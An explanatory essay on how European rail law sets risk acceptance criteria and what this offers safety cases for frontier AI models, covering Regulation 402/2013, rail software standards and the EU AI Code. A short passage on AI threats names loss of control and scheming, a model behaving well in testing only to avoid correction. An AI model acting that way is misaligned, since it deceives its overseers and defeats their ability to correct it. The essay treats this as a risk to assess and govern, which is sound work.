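# Setting acceptance thresholds for AI safety cases: what rail risk principles offer

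## Safety cases and the question of how much risk is acceptable

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers and operators write them for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways, military aircraft and self-driving cars, usually before a decision to build, license or operate something that could kill people. Since 2024 researchers have proposed them for advanced AI models too, and a few companies have started to use them. The method does not specify how much risk a system may carry and still count as safe, so that limit has to come from elsewhere. European rail law has explicit rules for setting it, which the European Commission wrote partly so that one country could accept another's safety assessments.

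Safety cases began in Britain. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) traces them to the nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, regulators set a goal instead of prescribing designs, and operators had to show how they had met it. This suits industries that change faster than rules can be rewritten, but it works only if the goal is precise enough that a safety case can fail to meet it.

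### From a top claim to its evidence

*Safety Case Notations*, a NASA working paper by Holloway, gives a small example of a safety case. The top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe, and two smaller claims support it. The first is that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard. The second is that they developed the software to the integrity level (a grade of rigour in development) that those hazards require.

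The first of these claims rests on evidence about three hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical check of a design against its specification, shows that H1 can no longer arise. The evidence for the other two is fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it and calculates its probability. This puts H2, a catastrophic hazard, below one in a million per year and H3, a major hazard, below one in a thousand per year. For the software claim, development records show that the primary protection system reached level 4 and the secondary system level 2.

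Besides claims and evidence, a safety case has an argument and a context. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims: if the list of hazards is complete, and each hazard is gone or rare enough, then the hazards are under control. The context is what the author takes as given, here the list of hazards, the guidelines on integrity levels, a definition of "acceptably safe" and the two yearly limits.

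Those limits determine the outcome, and Holloway takes them from a document labelled only "reference Z". Suppose the fault tree estimate for H2 is one in two million per year. H2 would pass with a limit of one in a million but fail with a limit of one in ten million, even though the system, the analysis and the logic are the same in both cases. Better evidence would make the estimate more precise, but it would not change the limit.

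A more careful top claim does not help much either. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance on setting out such arguments as diagrams, recommends claiming that a system is acceptably safe to operate within a named operating concept, rather than just that it is acceptably safe. This wording specifies where the claim holds but still leaves "acceptably" undefined.

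In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) use slightly different names for the four parts (objectives, arguments, evidence and scope) and treat the objective as a separate decision. Under regulation, they expect the regulator to set it. If a developer picks its own, they want reviewers to assess the choice. In their sample objective, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A case could fail that test, but the figures are an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues give no argument for either of them.

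### Hazard, risk and criterion

Rail law precisely defines most of the terms involved. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs how companies assess changes to the railway, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident. It defines risk as how often accidents and incidents cause harm, combined with how severe that harm is. For example, a signal that can wrongly show green is a hazard, and the risk is how often collisions result and how many people they kill and injure.

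The same text defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Applying this definition requires a risk acceptance criterion, which is the terms of reference, numerical or not, by which an assessor judges whether a specific risk is acceptable. A risk that meets the criterion is low enough to need no immediate further reduction. When a rail company estimates a risk explicitly, the European Commission requires the criterion to come from, or be based on, Union law or rules that member states have formally notified.

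The criterion may apply to each hazard separately or to all of them together. In Holloway's example, it applies to each hazard separately. A system with fifty catastrophic hazards, each with a likelihood just under one in a million per year, would meet that criterion even though it would produce a catastrophe about once in 20,000 years.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have removed the hazards they can and reduced the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the level before any safeguards. For a language model, the inherent risk is that of the model without safety training, filters or monitoring, and the residual risk is the risk that remains with them in place. Mature industries compare residual risk with a criterion fixed beforehand, but the paper finds that AI developers mostly use a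 model's abilities as a stand-in for risk.

Safety engineers also distinguish individual risk, which is each person's chance of dying, from societal risk, which is the chance of many deaths at once. Take two systems that each expose 100,000 people equally. The first kills an average of one person a year, in separate accidents. The second kills 1,000 people in a single accident about once in a thousand years and otherwise harms nobody. Both average one death a year, so the individual risk is one in 100,000 a year in each, but the second system has a much higher societal risk. European rail law makes a rougher version of the same distinction. It separates a "critical accident", which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, from a "catastrophic accident" with multiple deaths, and it requires a lower failure rate where a failure could lead to a catastrophic accident.

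When a technology could cause extinction, the risk to each person can be very low while the expected death toll is high. Ziosi and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry regards a risk of death below one in a million per plant-year as broadly acceptable. If a technology had a chance of just under one in a million per year of killing everyone alive, each person's annual risk from it would also be just under one in a million. The expected toll would still be about 8,000 deaths a year, not counting everyone who would have been born later. A limit designed to protect each person separately therefore cannot determine how much extinction risk is tolerable.

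### How safety cases came to AI

Two 2024 papers applied safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds: that the model is unable to cause serious harm, that control measures would stop it, that it reliably behaves well even though it could do harm, or that other AI systems have judged it safe. In the other paper, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI expected early cases to depend on inability, and expected that argument to stop working as models grew more capable. They also sketched a second way of sorting arguments, into direct risk estimates, comparisons with other systems, and guidelines, which they credited in a footnote to the three risk acceptance principles of European rail.

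Uptake since then has been quick but partial. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have helped write templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the few developers that use safety cases apply them to particular risks rather than to a system's overall risk.

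In March 2026 three researchers at the University of York argued that this work had borrowed the name of the safety case and left out much of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object most of all to its concentration on the moment of deployment. An aircraft engine is safe to fly, they point out, because of engineering decisions taken throughout its development, and tests before release are only one step among many. A developer who tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and declares it safe has skipped most of those steps. The York researchers also miss:

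- systematic identification of hazards, in place of a short list of alarming capabilities;
- a record of residual risk, with a named owner who decides whether to accept it;
- a hazard log, which tracks each hazard and the action taken on it;
- safety requirements derived from agreed industry standards, which frontier AI does not yet have.

This criticism applies to some of the literature more than the rest. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document that the developer starts during design and updates after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the treatment brief. Habli and colleagues had made a related complaint a year earlier, that frontier AI safety cases assess a model's capabilities in isolation from the setting where people will use it.

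The York paper offers less on the acceptance level itself. Feakins and colleagues include "setting out an acceptable level of risk" among the normal steps of risk management, but they leave regulators, users and developers to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. The top goal in their worked example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, with no frequency specified. They recognize that if a deployment carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite, and then no frequency above zero is low enough. They address this with ALARP, the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable.

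The safety case method is itself open to doubt. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has shown conclusively that they work. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. A clear acceptance criterion would not prevent that, but without one a reviewer has little basis for challenging a well-written case that reaches the wrong conclusion.

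### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

Rail regulators and AI researchers both use the word "catastrophic", but AI researchers use it for much larger harms. The definition in the rail regulation that the European Commission first adopted in 2013 covered fatalities, multiple severe injuries or major environmental damage. The 2015 amendment narrowed it to accidents that typically affect many people and kill more than one.

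| Source | What counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Rail regulation, 2013 text | Fatalities, multiple severe injuries or major damage to the environment |
| Rail regulation since 2015 | An accident that typically affects a large number of people and causes multiple fatalities |
| Clymer and colleagues, as Feakins and colleagues quote them | Thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage |
| Buhl and colleagues | For example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or significant disruption of the social and political order |

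The AI definitions of "catastrophic" set a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so they also cover the death of a large part of humanity, permanent human disempowerment and extinction. The death of all eight billion people would be about four billion times as many deaths as a train accident that kills two, so the shared word alone does not justify applying a rail target for "catastrophic" failures to AI.

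The procedures also differ. A rail engineer first identifies the hazard and then classifies it by the most credible unsafe consequence of the failure. Some AI authors include severity in the definition of what they are looking for. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars. Under the rail definition, it is a hazard from the start, and its severity is a separate question.

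Four kinds of threat dominate the AI literature. A model could help someone without specialist training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out cyberattacks, or make attackers faster and more numerous. It could deceive and manipulate enough people to disrupt politics. Finally, developers could lose control of a model that pursues aims they never intended. Such a model might behave well in testing only to avoid correction, which researchers call scheming or deceptive alignment.

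The weapons threat, like much of the cyber threat, involves a person who wants to do harm. Habli and colleagues stress that a model does not cause this kind of harm without someone who has the motive and the materials. How often it happens therefore depends on how many such people there are and what other help they can find. It is not obvious how to include either factor in a fault tree built from component failure rates.

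### Three answers from rail law

European rail law offers three ways to conclude that a risk is acceptable. A company may apply a recognised code of practice, a written set of rules known to control the hazard. It may show that the new system is at least as safe as a similar one with a proven record. Or it may estimate how often harm will occur and how severe it will be, and compare the result with a legal criterion.

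Each of the three routes needs different evidence. A code of practice needs a record of controlling the same hazard, a comparison needs an existing system that has run safely in similar conditions, and an estimate needs figures robust enough that a small change in the assumptions would not reverse the conclusion. Whether any of these routes can set the acceptance level for catastrophic AI risk depends on what rail engineers must produce under it and whether AI developers have or could obtain the equivalent.

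## How European rail law accepts a risk

Rail companies take one of these three routes when they make a change, such as introducing a new train, installing a new signalling system or merging two maintenance departments. Choosing a route is one step in the procedure set out in Regulation 402/2013. The procedure begins with deciding whether the change is important enough to need it and ends with a written declaration that the risks are under control.

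### Why Europe needed a common method

Until 2009, European countries had no shared way of specifying how safe a railway system had to be, or of showing that it was that safe. A system with a good record in one country often had to be assessed again in another. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), the first version of the law, lists this lack of a common approach among the obstacles to an open rail market. Risktec, a safety consultancy, described approval costs as unnecessarily high where several countries used the same or similar technology.

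Engineers were already using all three principles on railways, in other kinds of transport and in other industries when the European Commission adopted them. The law added a common sequence of steps, a minimum set of documents and a rule of mutual recognition. Under that rule, once a system has gone through the procedure, a second assessor may not question the first assessor's report. This applies only if the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, and if the first assessment used equivalent risk acceptance criteria.

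The 2004 Railway Safety Directive, on which the regulation is based, also required the common methods to maintain a high level of safety and, where necessary and reasonably practicable, improve it. The existing railway's level of safety was therefore the baseline. For most changes, it was enough to show that they would not make the railway less safe, without working out from first principles how many deaths were acceptable.

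### Six tests for a significant change

The full procedure applies only to significant changes. The company making the change, which the law calls the proposer, first considers whether it affects safety at all. If it does, and if the country has no rule of its own on the matter, the proposer judges its significance by six tests:

- **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
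- **Novelty:** what is new to the rail sector, and also what is new only to this company.
- **Complexity:** how complex the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the company would be unable to watch the change throughout its life and step in when necessary.
- **Reversibility:** whether the company would be unable to go back to the earlier system.
- **Additionality:** what the change amounts to together with other recent safety-related changes that the company did not judge significant.

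The European Commission attached no weights or thresholds to these tests. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), the British regulator's guidance, suggests a way to combine them. The proposer starts with additionality, because earlier changes may belong to the change under review. The proposer may not split a significant change into small, insignificant ones. The proposer then uses novelty and complexity to estimate how uncertain the outcome is, and combines that uncertainty with the failure consequence. The change is significant if both are high and not significant if both are low. In the cases in between, the proposer decides using monitoring and reversibility.

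The regulator reads reversibility broadly to include any intervention early enough to prevent or limit harm, because engineers can seldom undo a change. The guidance also offers a shortcut, under which a change is probably not significant if the proposer is confident they have found every hazard with more than a negligible risk, and either knows how to control those hazards or is confident that the controls will be straightforward to find.

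The weak point is that the proposer decides whether a change is significant, and must spend time and money if it decides that it is. The independent assessor cannot question that decision, although the national safety authority may check it later. Jovicic (2020) reports in *Regulation 402/2013 on the CSM for risk assessment*, a presentation for the EU Agency for Railways, that many companies misuse the concept of a significant change to avoid both the procedure and the assessor.

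Five years later the agency had much the same complaint. Michiels and Spanhoff (2025), in *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, report that companies treat fewer than 5% of changes as significant, most of them technical. The figure comes from a 2017 survey with few respondents, and a low share does not prove abuse, because many changes to a railway are minor. More tellingly, they report that companies concentrate on showing that a change is not significant, even though showing this properly already takes a formal risk assessment. If a change is not significant, the company must still control its risks, but it may use its own method and need not appoint an assessor.

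### From the system definition to the declaration

Suppose a train operator fits its regional trains with a new door controller. Previously, the driver chose which side to open. The new controller works out the train's position from a digital map and automatically opens the doors on the platform side. The change is complex and new to the operator, and a failure could kill someone, so the operator treats it as significant.

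The operator first defines the system's purpose, functions, boundary, interfaces, environment and existing safety measures, and states the assumptions that limit the assessment. The interfaces include the driver's display, the brakes and the traction power. One assumption here is that the map shows every platform correctly. The definition must also cover emergencies, such as passengers leaving a train that has stopped in a tunnel.

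Next, a team with wide-ranging expertise identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards. The European Commission prescribes no technique, so the team may use checklists, structured discussions, fault trees or other methods. Jovicic stresses that the result depends on the analysts' knowledge, imagination and integrity, and that a company can control only the hazards it has identified.

The team can set a hazard aside at this stage as "broadly acceptable" if its risk is so small that adding any safety measure would be unreasonable. The Office of Rail and Road gives the examples of a meteorite impact, which is extremely rare and extremely severe, and a paper cut, which is common and trivial. It expects few hazards to qualify. The meteorite impact qualifies because no feasible measure would control it, so even an unlikely disaster should stay in the analysis if a cheap measure could prevent it.

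The proposer must also justify each classification so that an assessor can check it. Together, the broadly acceptable risks must stay within "a defined proportion of the overall risk", but the European Commission leaves others to define that proportion. Without such a limit, a company could split one large risk into many small hazards and dismiss each one.

The operator applies at least one of the three principles to every other hazard. The measures that make the risk acceptable then become safety requirements.

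| Hazard | Basis for accepting the risk | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A closing door traps a passenger | Code of practice: a recognised standard for train doors covers this hazard | The standard's limit on closing force, and its obstacle detection |
| The train leaves with a door open | Reference system: the old trains have run safely on the same lines with a device that blocks traction power until the doors lock | The same device, built to the same safety requirements |
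| The doors open on the side away from the platform | Explicit estimation: no code or existing system covers automatic choice of side | An independent check of the side, with a maximum failure rate |
| A passenger grazes a hand on the door trim | Broadly acceptable | None, but the hazard stays on record with the reason |

Only the hazard of doors opening on the wrong side needs a calculation. If the controller picks the wrong side once in 10,000 operating hours, and the independent check misses one in 2,000 of those errors, the doors will open on the wrong side about once in 20 million hours. Since 2015 the legal design target for a failure that typically kills very few people has been at most once in 10 million operating hours, so the design passes.

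The estimate also has to be robust. If the check missed one error in 500, the rate would be one in 5 million and the design would fail. Worse, the multiplication is valid only if the controller and the check fail independently. If both use the same faulty map, the check might miss nearly every error the map causes. An assessor would therefore want to know where the figure of 2,000 came from.

The operator must then show that the finished system meets every requirement. If a measure proves inadequate, or the operator finds a new hazard during testing, it reassesses the risk. It can pass a hazard to someone better placed to control it, such as the track owner who maintains the map. That hazard counts as controlled only once the other party has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution.

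A hazard record lists each hazard's origin, the safety measures, the acceptance principle used and who is responsible for controlling the hazard, along with assumptions about the system. The company that runs the system maintains the record after the change enters service, and the British regulator expects updates when new accident data arrive or an assumption changes. After an independent assessment, the proposer declares in writing that all identified hazards and their risks are controlled to an acceptable level, but none of the three principles is applied to hazards the team did not identify.

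### Free choice or a fixed order

Guides to the regulation disagree on whether a proposer may choose freely among the principles. In a 2014 newsletter, Risktec described "a prescribed order of priority", with codes of practice first, reference systems next, and explicit estimation only where neither is practical. Jovicic writes "No order of priority" on the flowchart of the process, and the Office of Rail and Road tells British companies they can choose any of the three.

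The legal text favours free choice among the principles. The recitals make the proposer responsible for choosing, Annex I allows "one or more" of the principles, and the assessor must not impose one. The argument for a fixed order rests mainly on point 2.5.1, under which the proposer must use explicit estimation for hazards that the other two principles do not cover. But this does not forbid estimation where a code exists. Estimation is also not the only fallback. If codes cannot make a risk acceptable, the proposer may turn to a reference system or to an estimate, and a system that falls short of its reference system may need measures from one of the other principles.

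In practice, though, companies have good reason to start with codes, because once a suitable code covers a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. Even in Jovicic's flowchart, the proposer turns to explicit estimation only after deciding against a code or a reference system, and Jovicic notes that the agency favours those two in its own guides. According to the recitals, explicit estimation is often used for complex or innovative changes, so it is the most likely route for a technology with few settled codes and no close predecessor.

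### Judgement, comparison and analysis

The three principles resemble an older classification. In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues distinguished three approaches to deciding how safe is safe enough. In professional judgement, technical experts decide. In what they called bootstrapping, the risks people already live with set the standard for new ones. Formal analysis, which includes cost-benefit and decision analysis, breaks the problem into parts and weighs them explicitly.

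Codes of practice correspond to professional judgement, since a code records what experienced engineers have found to work. Reference systems correspond to bootstrapping, and explicit estimation to formal analysis. The match is loose in each case:

- Professional judgement runs through the whole rail procedure. Experts decide whether a change is significant and which hazards are broadly acceptable, whatever principle they use later.
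- Bootstrapping covers far more than a comparison with a similar train. It includes comparisons with unrelated activities and with natural hazards, which brings it closer to MEM, the German-origin rule that ties a new system's risk to the natural death rate.
- Formal analysis in the book's sense weighs benefits and costs along with risks. Explicit estimation in rail compares a risk with a criterion and leaves the benefits out.

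Fischhoff and colleagues also held that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. Each option has its own risks, costs and benefits, so a level of risk that is acceptable in one decision may be unacceptable in another where a safer alternative exists. Under rail law, by contrast, a proposer can accept risks one hazard at a time without showing that the change is worth making. Leaving that question out is sensible for a door controller, because society decided long ago that it wants trains. But people still disagree about whether to build an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, and a procedure that starts from a proposed change has no step for deciding that.

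### A revision under way

The EU rail agency wants to revise the regulation but keep its core. Michiels and Spanhoff find the Annex I procedure clear and consistent with international standards, and they do not propose to amend it. They think the problem is that only a small minority of companies understand the method well and apply it correctly, after some twenty years of EU legislation meant to move railways from following rules to managing risks. One of their proposals is to use the procedure for risk assessment generally, so that less depends on whether a change is judged significant. If that does not win support, they would clarify the six tests for significance, but without numerical thresholds, which they fear companies would misapply.

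UNIFE (2026), which represents the European rail supply industry, sees more merit in the tests. It wants vehicle authorisation to use them again, because companies and authorities interpret the current wording, "overall safety level", differently.

In June 2026 the EU revision was still at an early stage. The European Commission presented a draft mandate for the review to member states at a committee meeting on 24 June, according to *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), a record of the meeting by the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen. The rail agency would have to carry out the review and draft a recommendation before the law could change.

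Britain has its own version of the law. *The Rail Safety (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) deleted the article on the law's subject matter and replaced "a Member State" with "Great Britain" in the article on its scope. The six tests and three principles remain, but mutual recognition with the EU, the main reason for having a common method, has ended, so British and EU assessors no longer have to accept each other's reports. More changes may follow. According to an April 2026 note to RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, a handbook for the British industry, a review is planned towards the end of 2026, after an updated regulation is released.

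### A new frontier model as a significant change

If the same tests applied to AI, the developer would be the proposer and the release of a new frontier model would be the change. The credible worst case is severe and includes the mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks that dominate the AI literature, though the test also takes account of outside barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining dangerous materials. A developer might argue that mass casualties are not credible for a particular model, but would have to document that argument.

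Novelty is high for a model with abilities that no earlier model had. It can also be high for a company that is catching up with a rival, because novelty includes what is new to the organisation. Complexity is high for any frontier model because engineers cannot trace its behaviour to design decisions, as they can with a door controller, and discover some of its abilities only by testing it after training. Under the British scheme, a severe consequence and an uncertain outcome are enough to make the release significant.

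Monitoring and reversibility matter more for modest updates, where the outcome is less uncertain. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch how people use it and can restore the previous version, although it cannot take back what users have already learned. The Office of Rail and Road cautions that monitoring equipment is not sufficient without procedures for noticing its warnings and reacting to them, which applies well to AI too. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, both tests suggest that the change is significant, because the developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers or recall the copies.

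Additionality would account for small changes that add up. Between major releases, a developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or relax a filter, and each change can look minor. Under the British reading, the developer would have to consider together all the safety-related changes since its last full assessment.

The rail experience suggests that AI developers should not be left to decide whether a change is significant. They would have the same reasons as rail companies to call a change insignificant, and probably stronger ones in a race with competitors. Rail law already allows a member state to remove the proposer's discretion by defining significant changes in a national rule. An AI regulator could do the same by listing every new frontier model and every release of weights as significant.

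The developer would then have to define the system, search systematically for hazards and find a principle for accepting each one. The British regulator wants rail companies to start this work early enough to influence the specification, which for an AI model means before training. Under the rule on transferring hazards, a developer that relied on DNA suppliers to refuse dangerous orders could not treat that hazard as controlled until the suppliers had evaluated the risk themselves and agreed to manage it.

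## Codes of practice in rail and in AI

Following a code of practice is usually the easiest way to accept a risk on a railway. In the door example, the train operator used a recognised standard and did not have to estimate how many passengers a closing door would injure. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models, but it works very differently from a rail code.

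### When a rail company can rely on a code

In rail, the European Commission requires a code of practice to be widely recognised in the sector, relevant to the hazard, and available to assessors on request. A company may use a less familiar code, for example one from aviation, if it can justify the choice and the assessment body accepts it. Codes can also include the EU's technical specifications for interoperability, which help trains run across borders, and national rules that a member state has formally notified.

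Once a company controls a hazard with such a code, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. If codes cover every hazard, the company can limit hazard identification to checking that the codes are relevant and finding where its design deviates from them. An independent assessor still reviews the work.

A company that deviates from a code must show that its alternative is at least as safe. Suppose a door standard limits the closing force to 150 newtons, and a manufacturer wants to make doors that close with 200 newtons but reopen at the first touch. It would have to show that these doors cause no more harm than doors built to the standard.

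When they chose the limit, the engineers who wrote the standard, not the company, decided how much risk is acceptable. They drew on their experience of which doors had hurt people. Experience also justifies reusing the code, because the regulation treats a code as relevant if companies have already used it successfully in similar cases.

Such a record is weaker evidence for rarer accidents. Suppose 1,000 trains follow a code for ten years, each running 5,000 hours a year, for a total of 50 million hours. If the accident never happens in that time, a statistician can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below one in 17 million hours. That supports a target of one in 10 million hours, but it is little evidence for a target of one in a billion. For the rarest accidents, engineers have to rely on the reasoning behind the code and on its record with smaller failures.

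### A code for software faults

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, is a code of practice for a less tangible hazard than a closing door. A software fault is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, so engineers cannot estimate a failure rate as they would for a relay, which wears out. Instead, the standard controls how they write and check the software. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, published it as *Railway Applications* (2023). It replaced EN 50128, which dated from 2011.

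The company first needs a safety integrity level for each function, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. On the Copenhagen Metro, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), door management is at level 3 and the interlocking, which prevents trains from being sent onto conflicting routes, is at level 4. Functions that need less rigour than level 1 are classed as Basic Integrity.

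The level determines which techniques the engineers should use. CENELEC grades each technique at each level as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, neutral or "positively Not Recommended". It also lists approved combinations. For the architecture of a level 3 door controller, one approved combination consists of:

- defensive programming, in which the software checks its own data for implausible values;
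- diverse programming, in which engineers develop several versions of the same program and compare their results;
- fully defined interfaces;
- a structured design method;
- one further technique, such as error-detecting codes.

One approved way to check individual components is to combine static analysis, which examines the program without running it, with testing and a measure of how much of the program the tests ran.

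If the company uses an approved combination, the assessor must accept it as valid and may check only that the engineers applied it correctly. If the company uses a different set of techniques and can justify it, the assessor may accept it but does not have to. This applies the regulation's arrangement to individual techniques.

The tables don't give the number of faults a given combination prevents, so a company that follows them relies on the judgement of the engineers who drew them up. The standard also starts from the system requirements, so software can comply fully and still implement a badly chosen one. The company has to catch that error elsewhere in its risk assessment.

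### AI in the rail software standards

The older standard, EN 50128, made very little provision for AI. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) found that the standard mentioned AI only briefly, as a way to forecast and correct faults and plan maintenance, and only for software at level 0, the lowest. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) confirms that the standard did not recommend AI at any higher level.

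EN 50716 continues this policy. CENELEC marks AI and machine learning as not recommended at all four safety integrity levels and neutral at Basic Integrity. A company may still use AI if it documents its reasons. But none of the approved combinations includes AI, so a company that uses it loses the right to automatic acceptance and has to persuade the assessor.

An annex to the standard explains why. Rail engineers normally break each system requirement into smaller software requirements, assign these to components and verify every step. A machine learning model acquires its behaviour from training data, so nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of it. Building the untrained model and the training algorithm is ordinary software engineering, and the existing rules can apply to both. The difficulty lies in what the model learns, and here CENELEC lists four problems that it was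 not confident anyone could solve with existing techniques or those under development:

- The training data must be so complete that the model is unlikely to meet a situation they do not represent.
- Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of it their tests cover.
- The model is useful because it generalises beyond its examples, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the right function.
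- A small change to an image can completely change how the model classifies it.

CENELEC concluded in 2023 that no generally recognised good practice had yet emerged. Wide recognition is the first condition for a rail code of practice, so companies had no such code to follow then.

The French rail safety authority reached a similar position. In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues (2024) point out that driverless metros have run since the 1980s in places such as Kobe and Lille, using conventional software and special equipment on the track. A driverless train on ordinary track would have to read the signals through a camera, which may require machine learning.

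A train's camera system might label what lies ahead as clear track, a person, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train would brake for a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but speed up to the permitted maximum for smoke. Confusing a tree with a rock would do no harm, because the train brakes for both, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. A code of practice would therefore have to take account of how the train responds to each label, as well as setting a minimum accuracy for the classifier. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed surroundings of this kind for a code to take into account.

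Boucault and colleagues think a formal proof of accuracy is hard to envisage and expect the safety demonstration to be partly statistical. They leave open how to show that the training data represent real conditions, how many tests are enough and whether learning must stop before the system enters service. They also want the operator to monitor accuracy in service, because even a different windscreen tint or a new type of signal could reduce it. A code of practice for machine learning on trains would have to settle these points.

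Progress since then has been slow. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, reports that railways do not currently use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track, where an error could kill. In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2026), with more guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. The British standards body, BSI, explains in *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications* that the amendment is limited to guidance because efforts to standardise AI for safety-critical fields are still at an early stage, and there are no mature, widely accepted standards to draw on.

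Rail engineers can wait because conventional software already does most of these jobs, whereas AI developers have no conventional substitute for a language model. But even with narrow systems, familiar hazards and decades of accident data, the rail engineers decided they did not know enough to write rules for AI in safety functions, so it would be surprising if anyone knew enough to write a complete code of practice for frontier models.

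### What the EU AI Code asks of developers

The EU AI Code helps developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on catastrophic risk, applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months and assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Companies that sign must always consider the four threats that dominate the AI literature, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

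Measure 4.1 covers the acceptance decision. For each of these risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The developer then describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justifies this approach. It must also add a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model's capabilities, later improvements in those capabilities, and safeguards that users find ways around.

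Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

These are substantial duties, but they leave the level of acceptable risk to the developer. In rail, by contrast, two train manufacturers that follow the same door standard have to meet the same limit on closing force. Suppose one AI company sets its critical biological tier at models that help a biology graduate reproduce a known pathogen, and another sets it at models that help an expert design a new one. A model between the two tiers would need stronger safeguards at the first company and might not at the second. Both companies could comply with Measure 4.1 if they justified their choices well enough.

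| | Code of practice in rail | Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the EU AI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Rules that control a specific hazard | A procedure for writing and applying one's own criteria |
| Who judges what is acceptable | The authors of the code, in advance | Each developer, for its own models |
| Support from experience | Successful use in similar cases | No comparable record for catastrophic risks |
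| Effect of compliance | The risk counts as acceptable without further analysis | The developer must still analyse the risk and justify accepting it |
| Deviation | The alternative must be at least as safe | No common safety level to compare an alternative with |

The EU AI Code is structured more like Regulation 402/2013 than like a rail code, since both set out a procedure for judging and reducing risks. But when a rail company estimates a risk explicitly, it must take its criterion for accepting that risk from EU or national rules. Under the EU AI Code, the estimate may be as simple as a score of "moderate" or "critical", and the developer decides which scores are acceptable.

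A rail code also records established methods. The European Commission, by contrast, often expects AI developers to use the "state of the art", which the AI code's glossary defines as research and technology that goes beyond best practice. This makes sense in a field where best practice may be inadequate, but methods at the forefront of research almost by definition lack a long record of success.

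The drafters of the EU AI Code may have had little choice but to leave out a common risk limit and a list of approved measures. Nobody had the evidence to set a common limit, and a list could have allowed developers to stop analysing risks too early. The Code at least keeps developers analysing risks. A separate rule relaxes some duties for models no riskier than one already assessed, but this is comparison with a reference system rather than reliance on a code of practice.

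### Legal status and enforcement in late 2026

Signing the EU AI Code is voluntary, but developers must still meet the legal obligations it covers. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. A developer that does not sign has to show compliance in another way. Meeting a harmonised standard would give a developer a legal presumption of conformity, which is closer to the effect of a code in rail.

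The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as the Chinese business news site Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

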